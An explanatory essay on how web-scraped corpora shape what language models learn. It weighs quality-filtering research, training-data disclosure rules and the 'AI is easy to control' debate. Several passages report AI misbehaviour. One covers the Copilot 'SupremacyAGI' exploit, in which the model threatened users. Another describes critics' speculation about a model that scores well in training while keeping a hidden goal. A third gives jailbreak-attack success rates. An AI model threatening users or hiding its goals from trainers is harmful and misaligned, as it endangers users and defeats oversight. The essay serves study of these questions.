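# Can we control what a large model learns when its training data is a large scrape of the web?

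## How a scrape of the web becomes a model, and what its designers decide

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program can write an answer to a question, a legal letter or a piece of software by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the passage and predicting the next one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models.

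Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run a very large body of text, called the corpus, through it. Passage after passage, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model's rules for prediction come from these adjustments, not from a programmer. The model picks up facts, grammar, arithmetic, prose styles and opinions as by-products of learning to predict.

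Most of a large model's training text comes from the public web. Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages, supplies text for most open training corpora, and some companies also run their own crawlers. Developers decide which of this text to use and how the model learns from it. People disagree about whether those decisions amount to control over what the model learns.

### From web page to training text

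Suppose someone describes a toy quadcopter on a hobby forum. A crawler, a program that visits web addresses and stores what it finds, copies the page as HTML, the code a browser uses to draw it. The copy includes the owner's remarks along with menus, advertisements and the forum's notice about who may post attachments. Another program then has to extract the text from the code. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) worked with a pool of 240 trillion tokens that an extraction program called resiliparse had produced from all of Common Crawl before 2023. One document printed in the paper, its words shuffled for an experiment, still contains words from both the quadcopter description and the notice about attachments.

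Extracting text from web pages is already a kind of selection, and even text that researchers call unfiltered has gone through it. A program that keeps only running prose will lose tables, captions and code, but keeping everything will fill the corpus with navigation menus.

The next step is to remove duplicates, since agency news reports, licence agreements and song lyrics appear on thousands of sites. Exact copies are easy to find. Software computes a short fingerprint of each document and deletes those whose fingerprints match. For near copies, a common method breaks each document into overlapping runs of a few words and compares the two sets of runs, $A$ and $B$, by the share they have in common, $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$. If that share is above some threshold, say 0.8, the software deletes one of the two documents. The designers' choice of threshold therefore determines how often a much-copied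 passage appears in training.

Filters remove more documents. Some are simple rules, such as one tested by Mohri and colleagues that keeps a document only if words from a list of eight, including "the", "of" and "with", appear at least twice in total. Another rule measures how much of a document repeats itself. Other filters are classifiers, small models that score, for example, how likely a document is to be English or how closely it resembles text that someone has marked as good. A strict pipeline of such filters, with deduplication, left 2.1 per cent of the tokens in Mohri and colleagues' sample.

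The developer then combines the surviving web text with books, code, scientific papers and other available sources, and must decide the proportions. If a collection of 10 billion tokens gets 5 per cent of a training run of one trillion tokens, training passes over that collection five times. Earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite found diminishing returns after around four passes. For their own runs, they chose no special weighting, so each kind of text counted in proportion to its share of the pool.

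### Predicting the next token

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model predicts. The standard choice is the next-token loss, which for a passage of $T$ tokens is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights and $x_1,\dots,x_T$ for the tokens of the passage in order. $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the token that actually appears at position $t$, given only the earlier tokens. The logarithm of a probability near 1 is near 0, and the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. With the minus sign in front, a confident correct prediction therefore adds almost nothing to the sum, and a confident wrong one adds a lot. Dividing the sum by $T$ gives the average per token.

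A model that spread its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens would have a loss of $\log V$, which is about 10.8 with the tokeniser Mohri and colleagues used. Their best model trained on a small unfiltered sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, reached a loss of 3.37 on other collections of text. At that loss, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the right token is $e^{-3.37}$, or about one in 29.

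To lower the loss, the training program takes a batch $B$ of passages, computes the loss $L_B$ on it, and changes the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_B(\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

$\nabla_\theta L_B$ is the gradient, a list with one entry for each weight. Each entry is how fast the loss on the batch would rise if that weight grew a little. Subtracting the gradient moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate $\eta$, a small positive number, sets the length of the step. In practice, developers also keep running averages of past gradients, scale the step separately for each weight, and raise $\eta$ at the start of training before letting it decline.

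Suppose the batch contains "The cat sat on the mat", and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.2 and "floor" 0.1 for the last word. The model derives these probabilities from a raw score for each token. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token is the correct one. This gives $-0.8$ for "mat" and $+0.1$ for "floor", so a step against the gradient raises the score of "mat" strongly and lowers that of "floor" slightly. The chain rule of calculus extends the calculation back through the network to every weight that contributed to the scores. The calculation has no term for truth or good conduct, so it treats a slander the same way as a correction of it.

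The weights that moved also take part in predicting other text. Call the gradient of the loss on one passage $g_a$ and on another $g_b$. For a small step on passage $a$ alone, the loss on passage $b$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\; g_a \cdot g_b .$$

Learning $a$ also improves prediction of $b$ if the two gradients point in similar directions, so that their product $g_a\cdot g_b$ is positive, and worsens it if they point in opposed directions. Training is useful only because of this spillover, since without it a model would improve only on the passages it was trained on. Designers don't set these products, which depend on all the weights at that moment and so on everything the model has learned before.

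### From predictor to assistant

Pretraining, the long first stage, produces a base model, which only continues text. In an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model receives the question "What's the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany, Italy and the UK, because the training data is likely to contain lists of quiz questions.

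Many developers end pretraining with a shorter stage, called midtraining, on more carefully selected text, such as textbooks, mathematics, code and synthetic documents (written by another language model to resemble ordinary ones). The two formulas stay the same, but the text changes and the learning rate usually falls towards zero. Designers put their preferred material in this stage because they expect text seen late in training to affect the model more than its share of the tokens would suggest.

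Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI published this method in early 2022 with a model called InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained its model on chat sessions that people had written, a step called supervised fine-tuning, which again uses the next-token loss. It then hired 40 contractors to rank different answers and used reinforcement learning to bring the model's answers closer to what the contractors preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text itself, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The formula no longer includes the human-written corpus, but the weights still reflect what the model learned from it.

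A base model learns to continue the speech of many characters, and a prompt can still bring out others after post-training has favoured one. In February 2024 users discovered that one leading question would make Microsoft's Copilot call itself SupremacyAGI, demand worship and threaten them with torture. Nobody at the company had set out to train such a character. Microsoft called the prompt an exploit and patched it within days.

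### Where designers can intervene

Designers can act on this process at four points.

| Point of intervention | What it is | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The tokens $x$ on which the model trains | Add, remove, rewrite or reweight text before training |
| Learning rule | The loss $L$ and the update, including $\eta$ | Make the same text change the weights differently |
| Weights | The numbers $\theta$ that training adjusts | Train the finished model further, or edit chosen weights |
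| Activations | The temporary numbers a model computes while it processes one input | Read them, or alter them while the model runs |

The size and layout of the network matter too, but designers settle those before training begins. The four points differ in how easily developers can change them. A new corpus or learning rule takes effect only through another training run, and developers can afford few of those for the largest models. Developers can change weights and activations in a finished model. Activations last only as long as the computation that produces them, so a change to them is easy to undo but must be repeated for every input.

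### Choosing, knowing and determining

"Control" over training data can mean choosing the data, knowing what is in it, or determining what the model learns from it. Much of the disagreement about control arises because people easily shift from one meaning to another.

Developers clearly choose what goes into a corpus, but they do it by choosing rules, which software then applies to documents that nobody opens. Nothing gets in unless someone's software put it there, and Mohri and colleagues can name the rule behind every deletion in their filtered samples.

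No one person could read the whole pool to find out what it contains. At about 0.75 words a token, its 240 trillion tokens are about 180 trillion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping about 1.4 million years. Mohri and colleagues put the best-known strictly filtered version of this pool at about 3.8 trillion tokens, which would still take the same reader about 22,000 years.

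Reading a random sample works well for finding common kinds of text in a corpus, but not rare ones. If someone reads 10,000 random documents and finds none of a given kind, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 documents in the corpus are of that kind. A corpus of a billion documents could still contain about 300,000 of them. Developers rely on software to scan the whole corpus, but a search finds only what somebody has thought to describe, and outsiders who plant documents have every reason to make them hard to describe.

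Reading a corpus from end to end would not settle what a model will learn from it. One reason is the products $g_a\cdot g_b$. Another is that any regularity that helps prediction lowers the loss, so a model can learn it whether or not a designer had it in mind. Understanding AI describes a small test of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The writer entered 143 words of a recent article by a colleague, Timothy B. Lee, that could not have been in the training data, and the model named Lee as the author. Identifying the author of a blog post makes it easier to predict the rest of the text. No row of the table above contains an instruction to learn this skill, though one anecdote is little evidence of how reliable it is.

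Choosing the training text, knowing what it contains and controlling how the model behaves don't always go together. A company that licenses a publisher's archive has chosen it without necessarily reading it. A scholar may know a public corpus better than the engineers who assembled it. And a developer might in principle get a desired behaviour reliably from a model trained on text that nobody has looked at, if later training were strong enough to override what the text had taught.

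### What developers disclose

People outside the companies still can't see most of even these choices, though they can see more than they could two years ago. According to Shen et al. (2026), California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a note by the law firm Goodwin, compares two of the first filings. OpenAI's briefly covers each of the statute's twelve categories of information, while Anthropic's goes through them item by item with more explanation. Both companies list kinds of source, such as publicly available information, non-public data from partners and data from users, but neither identifies a specific dataset. Apple (2026) does much the same, listing licensed, open-source and synthetic data and data from user studies, though it also names its own web crawler, Applebot.

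Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has, since 2 August 2025, required every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form and sets a common minimum for what the summary must include. Compliance was slow. In December 2025, Open Future's opinion piece *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complained that OpenAI with GPT-5 and Google with Gemini 3 had offered only very brief descriptions in their model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model. The following spring, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* still found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

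That has changed. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the company's current flagship, is dated 2 September. OpenAI states in the second summary that its disclosures on the types and quantities of training data apply to the model and all later releases in its lifecycle, so one summary can cover several versions of a model. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* adds that the summaries are very hard to find, and that the lab's researchers found those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra among the models whose summaries it could not find. A missing summary is not always a breach, because models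 that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish one (Maynard, 2026).

Maynard's reading of the filing by xAI, which makes the Grok models, is a fair guide to what the European form achieves. The form creates a record of source categories that can be compared across companies, which did not exist before. But its size bands are too broad to compare how much data companies used, it does not identify individual copyrighted works, and companies report all the figures themselves without an audit.

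None of this lets an outsider tell whether a given page was in a given corpus. Even a summary that named Common Crawl would also need to give the version of the archive, the extraction program and the filters. Mohri and colleagues specify all of these for their own models, the largest of which has 7 billion weights. Researchers who want to know how a corpus affects a model therefore often train their own models on open text, well below commercial scale, and have to argue that the results carry over to commercial models.

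### The argument that AI is easy to control

In late 2023, the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published an essay called *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent, and much of their case rests on developers' access to their systems. The following account of their argument draws on two critical replies that quote the essay at length: *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) and *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*.

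1. Artificial neural networks are "white boxes". People can observe and modify everything inside them, which nobody can do with a brain.
2. Developers have full control over an AI's "sensory environment", whether that consists of text, images or anything else.
3. Optimisation algorithms turn this access into changes of behaviour. With the same access to a human brain, one could compute which changes to its synapses would produce a desired behaviour. Gradient descent, the update rule given above, does this for networks, and if a network harboured a secret plan to kill its makers, gradient descent would dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it for something that improves performance.
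4. Experiments on AIs are cheap and exactly repeatable, because the experimenter can reset the system each time and test it in many simulated settings.
5. Human values are fairly simple, since nearly everyone in a society shares them and children pick them up within a few years. A system can therefore learn them early.

Belrose and Pope argue that AIs should be easy to control and align with human values, and that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next. Their argument relies heavily on a comparison with child-rearing. Parents have only "crude and error-prone tools", they write, yet most people turn out reasonably pro-social, so developers, who have far better tools, should do better.

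In the essay, "sensory environment" means whatever reaches the system. If that includes training as well as use, the corpus is the largest part of the environment, and the argument implies that a developer who chooses the text and can rewrite the weights can shape what the model becomes.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical AI built along the lines of the brain, is much more pessimistic about extinction than Belrose and Pope. But he agrees that anyone who trains a language model can view all of its billions of weights and activations and perform gradient descent on the weights, which nobody could do even with a mouse. His main objections are that people might fail to use an easy solution if they had one, and that the claims in Belrose and Pope's essay would not apply if the most powerful future systems did not learn the way language models do. For systems that do, he writes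 that many of the optimistic claims seem "pretty plausible" to him, and that the pessimistic ones do too. He also thinks that most of a language model's behavioural inclinations come from pretraining and that later tuning matters less. If he is right about that, control over the corpus matters a great deal.

#### Access and understanding

Byrnes observes that if a model reliably answers a certain prompt with "apple", it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it does not answer "banana". When an airplane pitches left in thin air, its designers can usually find out why fairly soon. *Some quick thoughts* argues more bluntly that nobody knows what each weight represents, so read and write access to the weights does not give control over what the system thinks about. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* calls the gap between having the weights and understanding them "huge".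 It treats having the weights as a reason for hope, but one weakened by the slow pace of research into what they mean.

Pope replied under *Quick takes* that this misses the argument. He wrote that "white box" refers to optimisation that uses a system's internals, and has almost nothing to do with understanding them. Such optimisation, he argued, controls a system better than optimisation from outside, even when the person running it has no idea how the system works.

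This description of gradient descent is correct, and the critics' case is weaker where it overlooks it. The update formula does not depend on anyone understanding the model, and developers have trained every existing language model without being able to read its weights. But each step lowers the loss only on the current batch, and many different settings of the weights can produce the same low loss on the same batches yet behave differently on inputs that training never contained. *Some quick thoughts* raises this point against the claim about secret plans. A capable system with almost any goal could score well in training if it understood that it needed to, and gradient descent would then improve its ability to score well without changing the goal. That scenario is speculative, but it is a matter of logic that a loss can correct only what it measures, and this limit applies to more ordinary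 cases too.

Belrose and Pope, then, need a claim about which of the many possible solutions training tends to find in order to get from low loss to good behaviour. Their fifth premise is a candidate. Pope's reply restates it as the claim that human values are easy to learn and to connect to decisions, so a model will acquire them before it is capable enough to be dangerous. The critics respond that a model may know what people value without acting on it. Neither side can settle this by argument alone, because it depends on what networks actually learn from given text.

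#### The unread corpus

Apart from any question about weights, the premise about the sensory environment is true of a model trained on a web-scale scrape only if control means choosing the data, rather than knowing what is in it. No person or team has inspected such a corpus in the ordinary sense, and it is so large that none will. A parent who gave a child the keys to a library with a million years of reading in it would have chosen the library, but few people would say that the parent controlled what the child read there.

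Belrose and Pope could reasonably answer that people can read text, unlike weights, and that classifiers can go through all of it at modest cost. A developer only needs to find the parts of the corpus that matter, and later training can correct the effects of anything the developer misses. The strength of this answer depends on things that can be measured: whether people can tell in advance which text matters, how much unwanted text a filter misses and how much difference that text makes, and whether later training removes what the corpus taught or only hides it.

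Some of the critics would not be reassured by success on these counts. *Some quick thoughts* argues that success in controlling weaker systems, which its author says he expected all along, is little evidence that we could control systems more capable than people. *Quick takes* raises the concern that the first theory of how such systems behave will have to be right at the first serious test. Experiments on present models cannot resolve that concern, and they can support the optimists only about systems of roughly the present kind.

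For those systems, however, the argument can be tested. If choosing the text is enough to control a model, the model should lack what its designers took out of the corpus, and it should not acquire a trait from text in which no reader can find that trait. If access to the internals is enough, a designer should be able to change one behaviour without changing the others. A developer who has control in the strongest sense should also be able to predict, before training starts, how the model will turn out.

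## Filtering for quality: how much of the web to keep

Developers select web text mostly with quality filters, which keep only a small fraction of a crawl's tokens. They built these filters to get a more capable model from the same amount of computation, and most of the field has assumed that a good model needs them. Mohri and colleagues tested this assumption by training models on Common Crawl text with no quality filter. Given enough computation, those models outperformed models trained on filtered text. If the result holds at full scale, developers will have a reason to drop quality filters, which would end most of their selection of web text.

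### What the filters measure

Mohri and colleagues applied five filters to the same sample of Common Crawl. The first three are single rules and the last two are whole pipelines.

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as probably English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Documents in which few lines, paragraphs or word sequences recur | 45.3% |
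| Stop words | Documents with at least two occurrences of common English words | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all three rules and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb text, minus duplicates, that a learned quality score ranks highly | 2.1% |

Language filters are the simplest classifiers. The filter in *CCNet* (2019), an early pipeline for cleaning Common Crawl, uses short runs of characters to identify each page's most probable language and give that language a score between 0 and 1. The pipeline discards pages that score 0.5 or less. A single processor core can classify a thousand documents a second this way.

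Quality is harder to score than language because someone has to supply an example of it. *CCNet* trained a small language model on Wikipedia and ranked each web page by how well the model predicted it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to tell raw Common Crawl from curated text, including Wikipedia and books. They kept mostly high-scoring pages but deliberately let some low-scoring ones through.

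Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built DCLM-Baseline for *DataComp-LM*, a competition in filtering one shared pool of web text. They trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from a set of instructions and answers for training assistants and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The other half were a random sample of web text that had already passed the RefinedWeb rules. The team kept the 10 per cent of documents that scored highest. A model with 7 billion weights trained on the filtered text scored 41.0, averaged over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When the team used Wikipedia as the example of good text instead, the score was 35.7. The team chose its examples by testing candidates, and reported that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing good training data.

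Such a classifier can easily learn something its designers did not intend. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a rebuilt version of the DCLM classifier that gave well-formed, informative texts, many of which read like news articles, a zero probability of being high quality. The sample of ordinary web text contained plenty of news, and the good examples were mostly questions and answers, so the classifier had apparently learned to mark down the news format itself.

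Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain why this happens. Let $p_H(x)$ be the probability of document $x$ in the good set and $p_L(x)$ its probability in the ordinary web pool. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_H(x)}{p_H(x)+p_L(x)},$$

which depends only on the ratio $p_H(x)/p_L(x)$. Suppose one kind of document has probability 0.002 in the good set and 0.001 in the pool, and another has 0.001 and 0.0001. The second kind is half as common in the good set, yet it scores 0.91 against 0.67, because it is so rare on the web. The filter therefore rewards distance from ordinary web text as well as likeness to good text. In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on school science questions. But for two of the good sets, the strictest filters produced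 models that predicted the good set itself worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool did.

There is also no agreed ranking of documents for a filter to approximate. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) compared three selection methods. Each kept its top 10 per cent of documents, and the three selections had only 19 per cent of their documents in common. Two of the methods were the researchers' own and ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Selecting for ten standard benchmarks gave the best results on those ten but ranked third on 39 others. In this sense, developers can steer a model's skills by choosing its training text, provided they can write those skills as test questions.

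### Training on everything

Earlier comparisons of filters mostly asked which text gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation. Mohri and colleagues asked which text gives the best model at any cost. For a dataset $D$, they looked for the lowest loss that any combination of model size $M$ and training length $N$ could reach:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\star}(D)=\min_{M,N}\ \ell\big(\mathcal{A}(D,M,N)\big).$$

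$\mathcal{A}$ stands for the training procedure and $\ell$ for the loss of the finished model on other collections of text. The difference matters because filtering has no downside while text is plentiful. In the 7-billion-weight round of the *DataComp-LM* competition, entrants filtered a pool of 7.85 trillion tokens to train on 138 billion. A filter that keeps 2.1 per cent of that pool leaves about 165 billion tokens, enough for a full run without repetition. Once training has used up the filtered text, a developer can only repeat it, use text the filter rejected, or find more elsewhere.

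Nobody has the computing power to run this test on all of Common Crawl, so Mohri and colleagues scaled down the data and the models together. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of 15 million to 1 billion weights on each version for many passes. They averaged the loss over three cleaner collections: the English part of a filtered web corpus called C4, educational web pages, and synthetic texts.

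The smallest model did better when trained on filtered text, and its curves showed no sign of the unfiltered sample ever catching up with the first four filtered versions. From 330 million weights upwards, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions once training had gone on long enough, and the curves crossed earlier for larger models. As the computing budget rose, the unfiltered sample went from the worst choice to the best. It did best when models were tested on collections of clean text, although fewer than a third of its tokens had passed the English filter. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but roughly similar.

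DCLM-Baseline might have done worse only because it had about 14 million tokens (2.1 per cent of 670 million), far too few for a billion-weight model. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated that comparison with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had, and the unfiltered sample still did better.

They then made the text worse on purpose. In one test they added documents of random words from an invented vocabulary of 10,000 strings such as "xkhqfm". In the other they added real web documents with the words shuffled, up to eight times the size of the original sample. Both additions hurt small models. The damage from random words shrank as models grew. After about 11 billion tokens of training, the model with 330 million weights did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except in the run with the most shuffled text, which had not yet caught up.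 A model can learn from shuffled text because related words stay near each other, as "France" and "Paris" do in a shuffled sentence about the capital of France.

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process bad text through components that do not interfere with those for good text, while a small model lacks the capacity to keep them separate. This fits a detail of the shuffling experiment. The benefit disappeared when they measured the loss on only the first token of a document, where nothing yet shows whether the document is shuffled. On this account, a large model learns to predict the bad text too, and uses the surrounding text to distinguish it from good text.

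### How far away the crossing point is

The larger the pool, the longer a model has to train before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. For a model with 1 billion weights, this happened after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes, and a model with 80 million weights did not reach that point with the 10-billion-token pool.

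Mohri and colleagues used these measurements to project how much computation a training run would need before the whole 240-trillion-token pool beat its RefinedWeb version. They estimated the computation for a run as $C = 6MN$, where $N$ is now the number of training tokens and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. They fitted the trend once with 600 training tokens per weight and once with four passes through the pool, and both fits put the crossover at about $10^{30}$ operations.

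The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the two fits describe very different models. By $C = 6MN$, 600 tokens per weight at $10^{30}$ operations gives a model of about 17 trillion weights and some 42 passes through the pool, while four passes gives about 170 trillion weights. The largest model in the study had 7 billion weights, and the largest pool was 24,000 times smaller than the one in the forecast.

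The largest training run of publicly known size is xAI's Grok 4, at about $5\times10^{26}$ operations, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures. The projected crossing point is 2,000 times higher. Epoch AI estimates that computation for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a 2,000-fold increase would take a little under five years. Epoch AI also warns that growth could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer, since it attributes about a third of past growth to longer runs. By Mohri and colleagues' own figures, then, filtering is the better choice for models now in training, and they expect it to remain important wherever computation is the bottleneck.

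The best threshold may loosen much sooner than that. Mizrahi and colleagues trained more than 500 models with budgets between $10^{19}$ and $10^{22}$ operations, and fitted the best percentage of tokens to keep as

$$F_{\text{opt}}(C)=4\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.25}.$$

Mizrahi and colleagues put the best share to keep at about 3 per cent for a budget of $10^{20}$ operations and about 30 per cent for $10^{23}$. Their formula reaches 100 per cent near $4\times10^{25}$, less than a tenth of Grok 4's budget, but that figure shouldn't be taken literally. They caution that another curve might fit better at extreme scales, and the shift was much more gradual when they trained models of a fixed size for longer. Their pool had also already been lightly filtered with simple rules, so keeping 100 per cent of it would mean dropping only the learned quality score. That is a smaller step than the one Mohri and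 colleagues have in mind, which may be why the formula reaches it at a much smaller budget.

Worries about strict filters predate both papers. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that aggressive filtering could make a GPT-like model worse on many tasks, and suspected that the cause was over-optimising a proxy for quality.

### What the loss does not measure

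Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict clean text and answer simple questions. They did no post-training and did not test how the models behave. They also did not study networks that use only part of their weights for each token, and their web text, from before 2023, contained little machine-written material.

They did consider false text. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will presumably learn it. To see when a filter would help, they analysed a simplified model that answers a question by polling the relevant training text. Let $p$ be the share of that text that gives the right answer, $b$ the fraction of right text the filter keeps, and $a$ the fraction of wrong text it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss on that question by

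$$-\log\left(p+(1-p)\,\frac{a}{b}\right).$$

The gain is positive only if $a$ is smaller than $b$, meaning that the filter keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. The gain is also small when $p$ is close to 1. The researchers searched Common Crawl for documents about exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported the correct answer. Medical genetics had the worst ratio, with an average of 2.80 supporting documents to 0.23 refuting ones. If every document counts equally, $p$ is about 0.92, and even a perfect filter would reduce the loss by only about 0.08. A strict filter that discarded most of the good documents on the subject could easily do harm.

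This works for astronomy and genetics because people who write about them online mostly repeat what is in the textbooks. But most of the web's text about, say, an ethnic minority or a quarrel between strangers may not show the conduct a designer wants from an assistant. There $p$ could be low and a good filter could help a great deal, but we have no particular reason to expect that scoring text by its similarity to popular Reddit explanations would provide one.

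An older experiment supports this. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models on corpora with different filters and found, to their surprise, that quality filtering made the models more likely to generate toxic text. It also made them worse at recognising toxicity. A filter for toxic text did reduce toxic output, though the models again lost some ability to recognise it. Developers who drop quality filters would therefore lose less control over a model's conduct than one might expect, because those filters were never a reliable way to control it.

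### Keeping toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that toxic text can be worth adding to the training data. They reasoned that a model that has rarely seen such text has no clear internal representation of toxicity, so later training cannot target it precisely.

Li, Chen and colleagues start from the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. They measure how entangled a concept is by its largest overlap with any other, $\max_j |v_i\cdot v_j|$, where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with some harmless concept, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also shifts them 0.8 units along the harmless direction. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features,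 a feature that was rare in training started out more entangled than the rest, and became less so as the researchers added examples of it.

For the main experiment, they trained models with the Olmo-1B design, which has about a billion weights. Every model was trained on the same amount of C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the corpus. They then fitted small classifiers to the activations to find the 30 places in the network where toxic and harmless text were easiest to tell apart, and shifted the activations there away from toxicity while the model generated text. They scored the output from 0 to 100 with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, on two sets of prompts. ToxiGen's prompts concern demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains sentence openings that tend to draw out abuse.

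| Corpus | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

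Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic on both sets. With weak steering, it was much less toxic than the model trained on clean data, and its loss on ordinary text barely changed. Above 10 per cent 4chan text, the steered models got worse again.

The last column shows that, at higher strengths, the same amount of steering raises the 4chan model's loss more. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering, since their losses are nearly equal. The 4chan model is still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82), but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33). Its advantage is clear under gentle steering, but depends on the test when steering is stronger.

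Other methods gave mixed results. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the model with 10 per cent 4chan text scored 27.45 on ToxiGen and the clean model scored 38.86, but after ordinary supervised fine-tuning the gap was under two points. Without steering, an automated attack that searches for prompts to get past a model's safeguards succeeded about 80 per cent of the time against either model. With strong steering, it succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time against the 4chan model and 46 per cent against the clean one.

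These were small models trained on at most 26 billion tokens, and Li, Chen and colleagues say that practitioners would have to find their own best share by experiment. The 4chan posts were added to a fixed amount of C4, so the models trained on them also had more training text overall, and more informal text. A practical weakness is that the method leaves a more toxic base model and depends on a correction that someone must apply every time the model runs. A company can do that when it runs the model on its own computers, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can leave the correction out.

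Other small experiments support removing toxic text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) studies models trained on a small corpus in which 3.39 per cent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences significantly reduced social bias and slightly harmed performance. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much without the same fall in bias, which suggests that removing toxicity reduced the bias and that the loss in performance came from having less text. Having a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences instead improved performance slightly, but bias hardly fell. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports better results from a different rewriting method, with much less toxic output and almost no loss on other tasks, though the rewritten text can lose sarcasm and emotional force and become more uniform.

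The disagreement is partly about when to measure the model. Toxic text makes the base model worse, but Li, Chen and colleagues are interested in the model after correction. A developer who adopts their approach gives up some control over the corpus to gain more control over the model's activations.

### The price of leaving text out

When computation was the scarce resource, discarding most of the web was an easy decision. Mizrahi and colleagues estimate that training on text chosen by their best selection method gives the same benchmark results as training on unfiltered text, with about a fifth of the computation. A developer could filter as strictly as it liked, for any reason, and save money by doing so.

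That changes as training budgets outgrow the supply of filtered text. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens per weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs 20 trillion tokens. Four passes through the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline supply only about 15 trillion. Mizrahi and colleagues keep the top 10 per cent of a large web corpus by default, which leaves 630 billion tokens, while production models typically train on more than 15 trillion. Synthetic text can fill some of the gap. Mohri and colleagues accept that it might postpone the point at which unfiltered text becomes the better choice, or remove that point altogether if junk turns out to help only by discouraging memorisation.

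Otherwise, each document a developer rejects will increasingly reduce the model's performance, and competitors who keep it will gain. A developer who moved from DCLM-Baseline to the full pool would have about 63 times as much text, and the added text would not be filtered for quality. The developer would still choose the crawl and the extraction program, but hardly anything about the content. Any remaining control over the model's behaviour would have to come from later training or from intervention in the finished model.

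The pressure to keep more text applies mainly to filters that discard it in bulk. A filter aimed at one dangerous subject removes far less, so a developer could use it even on an otherwise unfiltered crawl.

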